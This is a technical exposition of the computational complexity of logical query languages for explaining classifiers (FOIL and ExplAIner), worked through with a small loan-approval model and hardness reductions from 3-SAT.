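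The theorem rules out a single formula that works in every dimension, but each dimension can still have its own formula. L0 and L1 pick out the partial instances with zero and one defined features. L2 holds one step above L1, L3 one step above L2, and so on up to the dimension of the model. In dimension 4, "z defines fewer features than y" is a finite list of cases: L0(z) and L1(y), or L0(z) and L2(y), and so on through L3(z) and L4(y). Replacing z ⊂ y in AXp with this list gives a correct formula for minimum abductive explanations in dimension 4. For the loan applicant, L2 is true of (1,1,⊥,⊥) and L3 is true of (1,⊥,1,1), so the formula accepts the first and rejects the second.

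Such formulas have to become more deeply nested as the number of features grows. The trees T(N+1,N) and T(N,N+1) both have dimension 2N + 1, but the second block is a minimum explanation for the all-1 instance only in the first tree. Duplicator survives k rounds on these trees if N is at least 3ᵏ, so a formula for 55 features needs rank 4 or more, and one for 487 features needs rank 6 or more. Building the levels one at a time nests about as many quantifiers as there are features. With n features, about log₂ n nested quantifiers are enough if the formula instead measures the distance between two nested partial instances by quantifying over a midpoint and then measuring each half.

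A program could generate the right formula for each model. But the query would then grow with the model, so data complexity guarantees, which assume a fixed query, would no longer apply.

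## How hard are FOIL queries to answer?

In FOIL's evaluation problem, the formula φ(x₁,…,xₖ) and the class of models are fixed. The input is one model from the class and k partial instances, and the task is to decide whether φ is true of them. The difficulty depends on both the formula and the form of the model. The query ∃x Pos(x) is easy for models in disjunctive normal form (an "or" of "and"s) but amounts to the satisfiability problem for models in conjunctive normal form (an "and" of "or"s), as noted in the first section. The query ∃x (Full(x) ∧ ¬Pos(x)), which asks whether the model rejects any instance, is easy for conjunctive normal form, because it is enough to check whether one of the "or"s can be false. For disjunctive normal form it is as hard as satisfiability, because every "and" must be false at once.

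Both queries are easy to answer on a decision tree, because a program only has to look for a leaf of the right kind. But in the FOIL paper, Arenas and colleagues construct a FOIL query that is NP-hard on decision trees and on ordered binary decision diagrams (OBDDs).

### Decisions that survive any single change

Call an instance stable if flipping any one feature leaves the decision unchanged. To express this in FOIL, we first say that z lies one step below x, and then that two instances differ in exactly one feature:

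Adj(z,x) := z ⊂ x ∧ ¬∃w (z ⊂ w ∧ w ⊂ x)

Diff(x,y) := Full(x) ∧ Full(y) ∧ ¬(x ⊆ y) ∧ ∃z (Adj(z,x) ∧ Adj(z,y))

Stable(x) := ∀y (Diff(x,y) → (Pos(x) ↔ Pos(y)))

Diff works because two different instances have a common part one step below both only if they agree on all features but one. The hard query asks whether a partial instance has a stable, accepted completion:

∃y (x ⊆ y ∧ Pos(y) ∧ Stable(y))

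In the loan model, the answer is no for every x. All five accepted applicants have a steady income, and each would be rejected without it. Three rejections, (0,0,0,0), (0,0,0,1) and (0,0,1,0), are stable because no single improvement would be enough to get the loan.

The query is in NP for any model that runs quickly, because a suitable completion is a short proof. Checking a completion takes n + 1 runs of the model, one for the completion and one for each flip, so the difficulty lies in finding a suitable one.

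Arenas and colleagues prove that the query is NP-hard by translating 3-SAT into it. 3-SAT is the NP-complete satisfiability problem for formulas that are an "and" of clauses, where each clause is an "or" of three variables or negated variables. In the translation, the tree has one selector feature per clause and one feature per variable. The tree tests the selectors in order. At the first selector that equals 0, it moves to a small subtree that accepts exactly when the corresponding clause is true. If all selectors equal 1, it accepts.

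The partial instance in the query sets every selector to 1 and leaves the variables undefined, so each completion gives a truth assignment. The tree accepts every completion because the selectors are all 1, and flipping a variable doesn't change that. Flipping a clause's selector sends the instance to that clause's subtree, which accepts only if the assignment makes the clause true. A completion is therefore stable exactly when its assignment satisfies every clause.

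For example, suppose the clauses are "p or q or r" and "not p or not q or r", with features in the order s₁, s₂, p, q, r. The query's partial instance is (1,1,⊥,⊥,⊥). The completion (1,1,1,0,0) is stable, because p = 1 makes the first clause true and q = 0 makes the second true. The completion (1,1,1,1,0) is not stable, because flipping s₂ leads to the second clause, which is false.

The tree grows only in proportion to the number of clauses, since each clause has its own branch. The universal quantifier in Stable computes the "and" of all the clauses, because a tree that computed it could be exponentially larger. The tree also tests features in the same order on every path, so the proof covers OBDDs too. Arenas and colleagues add that the query needs only two variable names, reused at different depths, so limiting the number of variables does not make FOIL queries easy to answer.

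### Formulas with one kind of quantifier

Restricting the formulas can make evaluation tractable. A formula is existential if it has no universal quantifiers and no existential quantifier under a negation. Any such formula is equivalent to one of the form ∃x₁…∃xₖ α, where α has no quantifiers. Universal formulas are defined in the same way, with ∀ and ∃ swapped. Arenas and colleagues prove that every query of either kind takes polynomial time on decision trees and OBDDs.

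Consider the query ∃x ∃y (Pos(x) ∧ Pos(y) ∧ ¬(x ⊆ y) ∧ u ⊆ x ∧ u ⊆ y), which asks whether the model accepts two different applicants who share the values in u. The algorithm tries to build x and y without listing all the candidates:

1. It assigns "true" or "false" to every atomic statement, such as Pos(x) or x ⊆ y, and keeps the assignments that make α true. The number of assignments depends only on the formula.
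2. For each inclusion x ⊆ y that should be false, it picks a feature to make it false. This feature must be defined in x and have a different value, or none, in y. There are n features and four combinations of values.
3. It copies the consequences. If x ⊆ y should be true, y takes over every value fixed in x, and x leaves undefined whatever y leaves undefined. If two requirements clash, the algorithm abandons this attempt.
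4. It fills in the rest. If Pos(x) should be true, the algorithm removes the branches that contradict x's fixed values and looks for an accepting leaf. If Pos(x) should be false, it leaves x's remaining features undefined and checks the model directly if there are none.

Filling in one variable never invalidates another. An accepted instance is full, so nothing lies properly above it, and a partial instance's undefined features don't constrain the partial instances above it.

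For u = (⊥,0,⊥,⊥), the query is about applicants without a home. They cannot differ on x2, so the algorithm must pick x1, x3 or x4 in step 2. One of the two applicants then has a 0 in the chosen feature, and the algorithm finds no accepting leaf for that applicant in step 4, so the answer is no. For u = (⊥,⊥,⊥,1), the algorithm can pick x2 and find (1,1,1,1) and (1,0,1,1), so the answer is yes.

For a universal query, the algorithm evaluates the negation, which is existential, and reverses the answer.

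A polynomial-time algorithm can still be slow. Four variables form 12 ordered pairs, so with 100 features, step 2 could involve up to 400¹² combinations, about 1.7 × 10³¹. This bound is pessimistic, as the FOIL paper's prototype took at most 2.5 seconds on random queries with up to four variables.

### Adding Full, AllPos and AllNeg

Existential formulas cannot even define Full, so they cannot express most explanations. The FOIL paper therefore adds Full, AllPos and AllNeg as basic predicates, which gives the fragments ∃FOIL⁺ and ∀FOIL⁺. Abductive explanations can be expressed in ∀FOIL⁺. A part y of an accepted instance x is an abductive explanation if AllPos(y) ∧ ∀z (z ⊂ y → ¬AllPos(z)).

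How hard these fragments are depends largely on two fixed queries. One of them is

PartialAllPos(x,y,z) := ∃u (x ⊆ u ∧ AllPos(u) ∧ ∃v (y ⊆ v ∧ u ⊆ v) ∧ ∃w (z ⊆ w ∧ u ⊆ w))

and the other, PartialAllNeg, has AllNeg in place of AllPos. The formula requires an extension u of x that guarantees acceptance and contradicts neither y nor z. If y sets a feature to 1 and z sets it to 0, then u must leave it undefined. The user can therefore fix some features through x, keep others open through y and z, and leave the rest adjustable. The query then asks whether some setting of the adjustable features makes the model accept whatever values the open features take. In the loan model with x2 open and the rest adjustable, the answer is yes, thanks to (1,⊥,1,1). With x1 open, it is no.

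On a perceptron, the query can be answered by adding the weights of the fixed features that equal 1, the positive weights of the adjustable features and the negative weights of the open features. The answer is yes exactly when the total reaches the threshold. With the loan model's weights 3, 2, 1 and 1 and threshold 5, the answer is yes when x2 is kept open, because the total is 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, but no when x1 is kept open, because the total is 2 + 1 + 1 = 4.

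Both queries are NP-hard on decision trees and OBDDs. The proof is again a reduction from 3-SAT, but with fewer selectors. For a formula with eight clauses, the tree first tests three selector features, then branches to eight subtrees, one per clause. The selectors are open and the variables adjustable. Since the tree must accept for every setting of the selectors, the chosen assignment must satisfy every clause.

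Arenas and colleagues state that, for any class of models, every ∃FOIL⁺ query takes polynomial time if and only if PartialAllPos and PartialAllNeg do. The "only if" half follows because both are ∃FOIL⁺ queries, and it implies the hardness on trees. The proof of the "if" half has a gap. It fills in the variables one at a time, but when two partial instances must both guarantee acceptance and also share an extension, the values chosen for one can contradict those chosen for the other.

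A specially built class of models shows that the "if" half is false unless P = NP. Each model has two switches, a and b, and pairs of features pᵢ and qᵢ. It accepts if both switches are 1 and rejects if both are 0. If only b is 1, it accepts when pᵢ and qᵢ differ in every pair. If only a is 1, it accepts when every condition in a list holds, each of the form "these three features are not all 1".

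PartialAllPos and PartialAllNeg are easy on this class. A partial instance that leaves both switches undefined guarantees neither outcome. If at least one switch is set, at most one of the two requirements matters, and each is easy to handle alone. But an ∃FOIL⁺ query can test whether some accepted instance x stays accepted when a alone flips and also when b alone flips. It does so by requiring two parts of x that satisfy AllPos, one with a undefined and the other with b undefined. Such an x must have both switches at 1 and meet both requirements. Each qᵢ then acts as the negation of pᵢ, so the list can express any 3-SAT formula, and answering the query is NP-hard.

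Every query in ∃FOIL⁺ or ∀FOIL⁺ still takes polynomial time on perceptrons, and so does every combination of such queries with "and", "or" and "not". This is because, for each feature of a perceptron, one value is at least as good for acceptance as the other, whatever the remaining features are. Partial instances that must guarantee acceptance can therefore all use the same values, so their values never conflict.

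Full FOIL remains hard on perceptrons. Arenas and colleagues prove this for the query from the previous section that asks whether a model makes any biased decision. They encode the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of a given list of numbers add up to exactly k, as a perceptron. The numbers become the weights of the unprotected features, a single protected feature gets weight 1, and the threshold is k + 1. The protected feature changes a decision only if the weights of the unprotected features set to 1 add up to exactly k. The bias query is easy on a decision tree, because a program can look for an accepting and a rejecting leaf whose paths do not conflict on any unprotected feature. PartialAllPos, by contrast, is hard on trees and easy on perceptrons.

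### Diagrams of bounded width

Restricting the models instead of the formulas can make all of FOIL tractable. An OBDD is complete if every path tests every feature, and its width is the largest number of nodes that test the same feature. The loan model has a complete OBDD of width 3. For example, after x1 and x2 are tested, three cases remain: rejection is certain, acceptance is certain, or the decision depends on x3 and x4. Arenas and colleagues prove that for any fixed bound on the width, every FOIL query takes polynomial time on complete OBDDs within that bound.

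The algorithm turns the whole formula into one diagram that reads the first feature of every variable, then the second feature of every variable, and so on. Each node has three outgoing edges, for 0, 1 and ⊥. To check x ⊆ y, the diagram compares the two values at each feature and tracks only whether the inclusion has failed so far. To check Pos(x), it follows the original OBDD and rejects if it meets a ⊥. For "and" and "or", the algorithm runs two diagrams side by side, which gives a diagram whose width is at most the product of theirs. For "not", it swaps the accepting and rejecting leaves.

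An existential quantifier removes the features of one variable from the diagram. Since the removed values could have been anything, each node in the new diagram represents a set of nodes that the old one could have reached. A diagram of width w has at most 2ʷ such sets at each level, so the new width is at most 2ʷ. A universal quantifier is equivalent to "not, there exists, not". For a fixed formula and a fixed bound on the original width, the final width does not depend on the number of features, so the algorithm runs in polynomial time.

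However, the constants can be enormous. A width of 10 can grow to 1,024 after one block of quantifiers and to 2¹⁰²⁴, a number with 309 digits, after a second block of the other kind. Many simple kinds of model also exceed any fixed width bound as they grow. A model that accepts if at least half of its n features are 1 has to count the 1s, so its width is n/2 + 1 for even n. The trees in the hardness proofs have a separate branch for each clause, and their width grows with the number of clauses.

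### Every level of the polynomial hierarchy

The 2021 result left open whether FOIL queries on trees could be harder than NP. The question matters in practice because a program could pass an NP query to a SAT solver. In the DT-FOIL paper, Arenas and colleagues prove that for every level of the polynomial hierarchy, some fixed FOIL query on decision trees is hard for that level. The ExplAIner preprint repeats this result, with an upper bound for a wider class of models.

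As an upper bound, each fixed query stays within some level of the polynomial hierarchy. We can move all of a formula's quantifiers to the front, where they form alternating blocks of "there is" and "for all". Each block picks a fixed number of partial instances, and the rest of the formula only checks Pos and ⊆. Evaluating a formula with k blocks that begins with "there is" is therefore in the k-th level, Σₖᵖ, for every class of models computable in polynomial time.

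The lower bound uses quantified Boolean formulas, whose quantifiers range over feature values instead of partial instances. For a model M with its features divided into blocks P₁, P₂ and so on, such a formula has the form ∃P₁ ∀P₂ ∃P₃ … M. It is true if there are values for P₁ such that for all values for P₂ there are values for P₃, and so on, that make M accept. Over the loan model, ∃{x1} ∀{x2} ∃{x3,x4} is true because we can set x1 to 1 and, if x2 is 0, set x3 and x4 to 1. But ∃{x2,x3,x4} ∀{x1} is false, because the model rejects whenever x1 (income) is 0, whatever the other features are.

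#### Why the last universal block costs nothing

For general propositional formulas, each additional quantifier block raises the problem by one level of the polynomial hierarchy. For decision trees, the problem is one level lower when the last block is universal. Once the features outside that block have values, the remaining problem is AllPos, which asks whether the tree accepts for every setting of the last block. A program can solve it in polynomial time by removing the branches that contradict the chosen values and checking that no rejecting leaf remains. A formula ∃P₁ ∀P₂ over a tree is therefore in NP. In general, k + 1 blocks ending in a universal one are no harder over a tree than k blocks over a general propositional formula.

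Arenas and colleagues show that for every odd k, deciding such formulas with k + 1 blocks over decision trees is complete for Σₖᵖ. The compact selector tree from the 3-SAT proof is enough to show hardness. The reduction starts from a quantified formula with k blocks over a conjunction of three-literal clauses. Since k is odd, the last block is existential, and deciding whether such a formula is true is known to be complete for Σₖᵖ. The reduction replaces the clauses with the selector tree and puts the selectors in a new universal block at the end. The tree accepts for every setting of the selectors exactly when all the clauses are true, so the new formula is true exactly when the original is.

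Odd k is all that the proof needs. A query that is hard for the third level is also hard for the second.

#### How FOIL encodes the blocks

FOIL cannot name the features in a block, so the user passes each block Pᵢ as a partial instance xᵢ that sets the features in Pᵢ to 1 and leaves the rest undefined. The formula SUF from the previous section, which holds when two partial instances define the same features, then restricts a variable yᵢ to the possible settings of that block. The preprint calls such variables guarded. The guard here does not make them easy to handle, since a block of 20 features still has 2²⁰ settings.

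The last step combines the settings into one instance. The join of y₁ and y₂, written y₁ ⊔ y₂, is the smallest partial instance that extends both:

z = y₁ ⊔ y₂ := y₁ ⊆ z ∧ y₂ ⊆ z ∧ ¬∃w (y₁ ⊆ w ∧ y₂ ⊆ w ∧ w ⊂ z)

The last inclusion must be strict. The preprint prints w ⊆ z there, which would make the formula false for every z, because w could be z itself. For two blocks, the whole query is

∃y₁ (SUF(x₁,y₁) ∧ ∀y₂ (SUF(x₂,y₂) → ∀z (z = y₁ ⊔ y₂ → Pos(z))))

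To ask about ∃{x1,x2} ∀{x3,x4} over the loan model, the user passes (1,1,⊥,⊥) and (⊥,⊥,1,1). The variable y₁ then ranges over the four settings of income and home, and y₂ over the four settings of debts and guarantor. When y₁ = (1,1,⊥,⊥), its join with each y₂ is an applicant with an income and a home. The model accepts all of these applicants, so the query is true.

The formula depends only on the number of blocks, with more blocks requiring more guarded variables. The tree and the division into blocks are part of the input, so for a given number of blocks, a single fixed query covers all trees. If a query is hard for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy or any higher level, no polynomial-time program with an NP oracle can answer it unless the hierarchy collapses, meaning that all levels above some point are the same.

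### Are decision trees still interpretable?

Arenas and colleagues note that interpretability is one of the standard arguments for using decision trees. The argument still holds for a single decision, because a reader can follow one path from the root to a leaf, and the features tested on that path form a weak abductive explanation. The hard queries concern many instances at once. To find a stable acceptance, for example, the reader would have to compare branches across the tree.

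Barceló and colleagues proposed measuring the interpretability of a class of models by how hard it is to answer questions about them. This measure depends on the choice of questions. Using a query language to cover many questions at once doesn't remove the dependence, because full FOIL is too broad to distinguish well between classes. FOIL queries stay within the polynomial hierarchy on any model that runs in polynomial time, and they reach every level of it even on trees, so by this standard trees have hardly any advantage over arbitrary circuits. Smaller fragments do show differences. Existential queries are easy on trees but can be NP-hard on formulas in conjunctive normal form, while trees and perceptrons each have an advantage on different queries. A claim that trees are interpretable therefore needs to specify which questions people will ask about them.

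These results also describe only how running time grows in the worst case. With 20 features, a program can settle the stability query by trying all 2²⁰ instances and their neighbours, which takes about 22 million runs of the model. The trees in the proofs encode satisfiability problems in their branches, and the proofs don't show that trees learned from data resemble them. A SAT solver may handle the stability query on a much larger tree, since the query is in NP.

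The queries at the higher levels are also unlike the explanations people usually ask for. They alternate many times between existential and universal quantifiers. Once a program can check AllPos and AllNeg quickly, as it can on a tree, it needs at most one block of unrestricted quantifiers to test any of the notions in the first section. A language could therefore drop most of FOIL's quantifier nesting and still express those notions.

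## How does the quantified layer bring in the classifier?

ExplAIner builds its queries in three layers. Formulas in the first, the atomic layer, use only ⊆ and ≼, so they can compare partial instances but cannot refer to the classifier's decisions. Arenas and colleagues prove that any fixed formula of this kind takes polynomial time to evaluate, although its quantifiers range over all 3ⁿ partial instances. The order of the features makes no difference to such a formula, so a program only has to keep track of how many features have each combination of values, not which ones.

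The second layer, the quantified layer, builds on atomic formulas and adds the classifier through two predicates, AllPos and AllNeg. FOIL defines both with a universal quantifier over all completions. ExplAIner takes them as basic and drops Pos, which users can recover as Full(x) ∧ AllPos(x).

No other part of the language refers to the model. In ExplAIner, the query for weak abductive explanations is

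wAXp(x,y) := Full(x) ∧ y ⊆ x ∧ (AllPos(x) → AllPos(y)) ∧ (AllNeg(x) → AllNeg(y))

To evaluate the query, a program needs the classifier for at most four checks, two on x and two on y. It can settle Full(x) and y ⊆ x without the classifier. Longer queries need more checks, but always of the same two kinds, AllPos and AllNeg. To use the language with a new kind of classifier, one therefore only has to write a procedure for each.

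### Checking all completions at once

A partial instance with u undefined features has 2ᵘ completions, too many to check one by one when u is large. On a decision tree, the procedures instead walk down from the root. If a node tests a defined feature, they follow the matching branch, and if the feature is undefined, they follow both. AllPos is true if every leaf they reach accepts, and AllNeg is true if every leaf they reach rejects. The walk visits each node at most once.

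For (1,⊥,1,1) in the loan tree, the program follows x1 = 1 and then both branches at x2. Both end in accepting leaves, x2 = 1 directly and x2 = 0 through x3 = 1 and x4 = 1, so AllPos is true. For (1,⊥,1,⊥), the program also follows x4 = 0 to a rejecting leaf, so neither predicate is true.

The method depends on the rule that no path tests a feature twice, which ensures that some completion leads to each leaf the program reaches. If a path could repeat a test, the program might take x2 = 1 at one node and x2 = 0 further down, and reach a leaf that no applicant can reach. *A Knowledge Compilation Map* (Darwiche and Marquis, 2011) shows that without this rule, no polynomial-time algorithm can decide whether a decision diagram accepts at least one input, unless P = NP.

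On a d-DNNF circuit, the program first replaces each defined feature with its value, an operation called conditioning. Conditioning the loan circuit x1 ∧ (x2 ∨ (¬x2 ∧ x3 ∧ x4)) on (1,⊥,1,⊥) gives x2 ∨ (¬x2 ∧ x4). The result is always another d-DNNF circuit, so the standard queries on it still take polynomial time, as *A Distributed Framework for Compiling and Reasoning with d-DNNF* (2026) points out.

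AllNeg is true if no assignment satisfies the conditioned circuit. The program can test this from the bottom up. An "or" is satisfiable if one of its inputs is. An "and" is satisfiable if all its inputs are, because the inputs share no features, so their satisfying assignments can be combined. Here x2 = 1 satisfies the circuit, so AllNeg is false.

AllPos requires every assignment to satisfy the conditioned circuit. The same bottom-up method can't check this, because x2 ∨ ¬x2 is always true although neither x2 nor ¬x2 is. The program could negate the circuit and test whether the negation is satisfiable, but Darwiche and Marquis left open whether d-DNNF circuits can be negated in polynomial time. The program can avoid negation by counting the satisfying assignments, since AllPos is true if there are 2ᵘ of them.

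To count satisfying assignments, the program multiplies at each "and" and adds at each "or", but the inputs of an "or" must first mention the same features. In x2 ∨ (¬x2 ∧ x4), the first input has two satisfying assignments because x4 can take either value, and the second has one. Ignoring x4 in the first input would give a total of 2 instead of 3. Darwiche's *On the Tractable Counting of Theory Models* fixes this by joining (x4 ∨ ¬x4) to the first input with an "and". This step, called smoothing, enlarges a circuit by at most a factor proportional to the number of features. AllPos is false here because only 3 of the 4 assignments satisfy the circuit. For (1,⊥,1,1), the conditioned circuit is x2 ∨ ¬x2, which both assignments satisfy, so AllPos is true.

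Counting also requires that no instance make two inputs of an "or" true at once. The shorter formula x1 ∧ (x2 ∨ (x3 ∧ x4)) violates this condition, and the same procedure would count three accepted completions of (1,⊥,1,1) instead of two. Darwiche and Marquis show that without this condition the satisfiability test still works, but no polynomial-time algorithm can test whether a circuit is always true unless P = NP. Such circuits would therefore support AllNeg but not AllPos.

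Darwiche also shows that a second pass over the circuit gives the number of accepted completions after dropping each defined feature on its own. For the proposed explanation (1,⊥,1,1), dropping x1 leaves 2 accepted completions out of 4, and dropping either x3 or x4 leaves 3 out of 4. No count reaches 4, so the explanation needs all three features. Two passes are therefore enough to confirm that part of an accepted instance is an abductive explanation.

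### Three rules for building formulas

The quantified layer has three formation rules:

1. Every combination of atomic formulas, AllPos(x) and AllNeg(x) with "and", "or" and "not" belongs to the layer.
2. If φ belongs to the layer, so does ∃x φ.
3. If φ belongs to the layer, so does ∀x (Single(x) → φ), where Single(x) means that x defines exactly one feature.

Single, the formula L1 from the discussion of FOIL, belongs to the atomic layer. The first rule covers wAXp and requests such as "a weak explanation for u but not for v". It allows "not" without restriction, because a program can quickly compute the truth value of each part and then reverse it. It also allows formulas with many alternating quantifiers, as long as they belong to the atomic layer and so do not mention the classifier.

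The second rule allows a search through all 3ⁿ partial instances. For example, ∃z (z ≺ y ∧ wAXp(x,z)) is true when x has a weak explanation with fewer features than y. It is true for the applicant (1,1,1,1) and y = (1,⊥,1,1), because (1,1,⊥,⊥) is such an explanation.

The third rule is much narrower. A model with n features has only 2n partial instances with one defined feature, so a universal quantifier over them is an "and" of 2n cases, which a program can check one by one. The condition Single(x), which restricts the quantifier to these instances, is called a guard. Arenas and colleagues had earlier used the nodes and leaves of the decision tree as guards in DT-FOIL, but Single(x) can be used with any Boolean model.

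The guarded quantifier is more useful than it may look. In the previous section, a decision was stable if no single flip would change it, and the FOIL formula for this had a universal quantifier over full instances. ExplAIner can go through the single features instead. The following formula asks whether the model makes a stable rejection, where Diff(y,z) again means that two instances differ in exactly one feature:

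∃y ∀u (Single(u) → ∃z (Full(y) ∧ AllNeg(y) ∧ u ⊆ z ∧ (z = y ∨ Diff(y,z)) ∧ AllNeg(z)))

For each feature value u, the instance z must contain u and differ from y in at most one feature. If y contains u, z can be y itself. Otherwise, z must be y with u's feature flipped, and the model must also reject z. In the loan model, y = (0,0,0,0) makes the formula true. Four of the eight feature values occur in y, and the other four give (1,0,0,0), (0,1,0,0), (0,0,1,0) and (0,0,0,1), all of which the model rejects.

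The rules don't cover joining two formulas that already contain quantifiers, but this is no loss for "and" and "or", because the quantifiers can be moved to the front first, as in the stability formula. But negating ∃z φ gives ∀z ¬φ, an unguarded universal quantifier over 3ⁿ partial instances. If the layer allowed this, the second rule could put another existential quantifier in front, the result could be negated again, and so on. The language would then regain the quantifier nesting that puts FOIL queries at every level of the polynomial hierarchy. ExplAIner therefore postpones negation until no more quantifiers can be added.

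### Why every formula in this layer is in NP

Arenas and colleagues prove in the ExplAIner preprint that if AllPos and AllNeg take polynomial time on a class of models, then evaluating any fixed formula of the quantified layer on that class is in NP. The witnesses for the existential quantifiers provide a short proof of each "yes" answer.

A witness is a partial instance, written with n symbols. If an existential quantifier is inside guarded universal quantifiers, the proof needs a separate witness for each combination of single features. With c nested guards there are at most (2n)ᶜ combinations, which is polynomial in n because the formula, and therefore c, is fixed. The proof for the stable rejection above consists of nine partial instances, one for y and eight for z.

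To check a proof, the program goes through the combinations of variable values. Once the variables have values, the formula contains only atomic formulas, AllPos and AllNeg, each of which takes polynomial time to evaluate. The number of cases can still be a problem in practice. With 100 features, one guard gives 200 cases, but three nested guards give 8 million.

The argument fails if the checks are hard. With multilayer perceptrons, for example, a program may be unable to verify a correct witness in reasonable time.

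### Checking that an explanation is the smallest

NP is also the best general bound one can hope for on decision trees. The query for a stable accepted completion, which is NP-hard on trees, fits the three rules, and so does PartialAllPos from the previous section. Few users would ask for either. The preprint proves hardness for a more familiar question, namely whether a proposed explanation fails to be a minimum one:

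nmAXp(x,y) := ∃z (¬wAXp(x,y) ∨ (z ≺ y ∧ wAXp(x,z)))

The formula is true if y is not a weak explanation, or if some z is a weak explanation with fewer features than y. The formula can negate wAXp because wAXp contains no quantifiers outside the atomic layer.

The proof starts from the problem of deciding whether an instance e has a weak explanation with at most k features on a decision tree T. Barceló and colleagues showed that this problem is NP-hard by a reduction from the dominating set problem on directed acyclic graphs, where the task is to find at most k nodes that together cover all the others through their edges. The remaining step is to turn the question of whether a small explanation exists into a question about one given candidate.

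Suppose T accepts e. Arenas and colleagues build a larger tree that first tests k + 1 new features. If all of them are 1, the larger tree accepts immediately. At the first 0, it moves to a copy of T. The new instance sets the new features to 1 and otherwise agrees with e, and the candidate explanation consists of the k + 1 new features. This candidate guarantees acceptance, so the only question is whether a smaller explanation exists.

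If e has an explanation with at most k features on T, the same features work on the larger tree, because every copy of T accepts and so does the extra leaf. The candidate is then not minimum. Conversely, an explanation with at most k features on the larger tree must leave one of the new features undefined, so some of its completions end up in a copy of T. Its features from T must therefore fix T's decision by themselves, so they are an explanation for e of size at most k. If T rejects e, the extra leaf rejects too and the argument is the same.

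For the loan tree and the applicant (1,1,1,1), k = 1 gives a tree with six features and the candidate (1,1,⊥,⊥,⊥,⊥). This candidate is minimum because no single feature guarantees the loan. For k = 2, the tree has seven features and the candidate is (1,1,1,⊥,⊥,⊥,⊥). It is not minimum, since income and a home, (⊥,⊥,⊥,1,1,⊥,⊥), guarantee the loan with only two features.

Subset-minimal explanations are much easier to find, although the formulas are almost the same, with ⊂ in place of ≺. The procedure that drops features one at a time finds one in polynomial time on a decision tree, and *Efficient Explanations for Knowledge Compilation Languages* (2021) proves that one abductive and one contrastive explanation can be computed in polynomial time for any classifier given as a d-DNNF circuit. The general theorem bounds the complexity of the hardest query in the layer, and a particular query can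 be far easier. An evaluator that passes every existential quantifier to a SAT solver would not use these polynomial-time methods for subset-minimal explanations unless someone programs it to recognise such cases.

The shortcut relies on the strict guarantee that every completion keeps the decision. If we require only that a fraction δ of the completions keep it, dropping a feature can raise that fraction as well as lower it. For the rejected applicant (1,0,1,0), the model rejects 3 of the 8 completions of (1,⊥,⊥,⊥), but 11 of 16 if we drop the income as well. Testing the features one at a time therefore no longer shows that an explanation is minimal. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) proves that finding even a subset-minimal explanation is then intractable on decision trees, unless P = NP. *Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees* (2023)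 shows, under an assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP, that the size of the smallest such explanation is also hard to approximate.

### The full language

The quantified layer can express that y is not a minimum abductive explanation, but users usually want to know that it is one. For this they need the third and last layer, which is ExplAIner itself. It consists of all combinations of quantified formulas with "and", "or" and "not". Minimum abductive explanations, which FOIL cannot define, now have a short formula:

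mAXp(x,y) := wAXp(x,y) ∧ ¬∃z (z ≺ y ∧ wAXp(x,z))

The second half is equivalent to ∀z (z ≺ y → ¬wAXp(x,z)), so unguarded universal quantifiers are available. However, no variable can be quantified after the negation, so these universal quantifiers never alternate with unguarded existential ones.

Some queries need an NP question and a coNP question together. Let u be a partial instance whose only purpose is to carry a number of features. The following formula is true if the smallest explanation for x has exactly as many features as u:

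∃y (wAXp(x,y) ∧ y ≼ u) ∧ ¬∃y (wAXp(x,y) ∧ y ≺ u)

For the applicant (1,1,1,1) and u = (1,1,⊥,⊥), the first half of the query is true because income and a home are enough, and the second half is true because no single feature is enough. A program can answer the query with one SAT solver call for each half, accepting if the first call finds a solution and the second does not.

The Boolean hierarchy classifies problems of this kind. Its first level is NP. A problem is in the second level if it is the "and" of an NP problem and a coNP problem, as in the example. The third level adds "or" with another NP problem, the fourth adds "and" with another coNP problem, and later levels keep alternating. Every fixed combination of NP problems with "and", "or" and "not" lies in some level.

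The upper bound for ExplAIner comes from counting calls to an NP oracle. A fixed query contains a fixed number m of quantified formulas, and each is an NP question if AllPos and AllNeg can be computed in polynomial time. The program makes m calls to the oracle and combines the answers. Neither m nor the level of the hierarchy depends on the model, so a query that needs two calls for the loan model also needs two for a tree with 500 leaves, though each call solves a larger problem.

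This is a stronger guarantee than Pᴺᴾ, the bound that Arenas and colleagues set out to meet. An algorithm in Pᴺᴾ may make more solver calls as the model grows, and it may need the answer to one call before it can formulate the next. For an ExplAIner query, all the calls are known in advance, so several solvers could work on them in parallel.

### Joining several trees under one selector

Arenas and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound. For every level of the Boolean hierarchy, some ExplAIner query on decision trees is hard for that level. They start from problems known to be complete for each level. The second-level problem asks whether, given two propositional formulas, the first is satisfiable and the second is not. The third-level problem adds a third formula, and the answer is also yes if that formula is satisfiable.

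The hardness proof for minimum explanations turns a single propositional formula ψ into a tree, an instance and a candidate, such that ψ is satisfiable exactly when the candidate is not a minimum explanation. But the evaluation problem takes only one model as input, and translating k formulas this way gives k trees.

The solution is to join the trees. The new tree has k selector features, and if only the i-th selector is 1, it continues with the i-th tree. The trees use separate features so that they cannot interfere with one another. To ask about the i-th tree, the user passes a partial instance w that sets the i-th selector to 1 and the other selectors to 0. The query then considers only explanations that contain w:

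rmAXp(x,y,w) := w ⊆ x ∧ w ⊆ y ∧ wAXp(x,y) ∧ ¬∃z (w ⊆ z ∧ z ≺ y ∧ wAXp(x,z))

Every explanation under comparison contains all k selectors, so the selectors don't affect which explanation is smallest. With the selectors fixed, the joined tree never tests the other trees' features, so a smallest explanation leaves those features undefined. The formula therefore gives the same answer as mAXp would on the i-th tree alone.

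For two propositional formulas, the complete query is ¬rmAXp(x₁,y₁,w₁) ∧ rmAXp(x₂,y₂,w₂), which is true exactly when the first formula is satisfiable and the second is not. A third formula adds ∨ ¬rmAXp(x₃,y₃,w₃), and so on. Each query needs a fixed number of oracle calls, but if the levels of the hierarchy are all different, as most complexity theorists believe, no single number of calls is enough for every ExplAIner query.

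### Queries that alternate

Suppose a bank wants to know whether an acceptance takes at least three features to explain. For a given applicant x, the user passes a partial instance u with three defined features and evaluates

Full(x) ∧ AllPos(x) ∧ ¬∃y (wAXp(x,y) ∧ y ≺ u)

This is an ExplAIner formula. It is false for (1,1,1,1), whose income and home are enough, and true for (1,0,1,1), whose only abductive explanation is (1,⊥,1,1). The bank might also ask whether the model accepts any such applicant. The obvious formula puts ∃x in front, but ExplAIner's syntax doesn't allow this because the quantifier would apply to a negated quantified formula. The restriction exists because naming an applicant who makes the formula true, such as (1,0,1,1), is not a complete proof. The checker would still have to rule out every smaller explanation.

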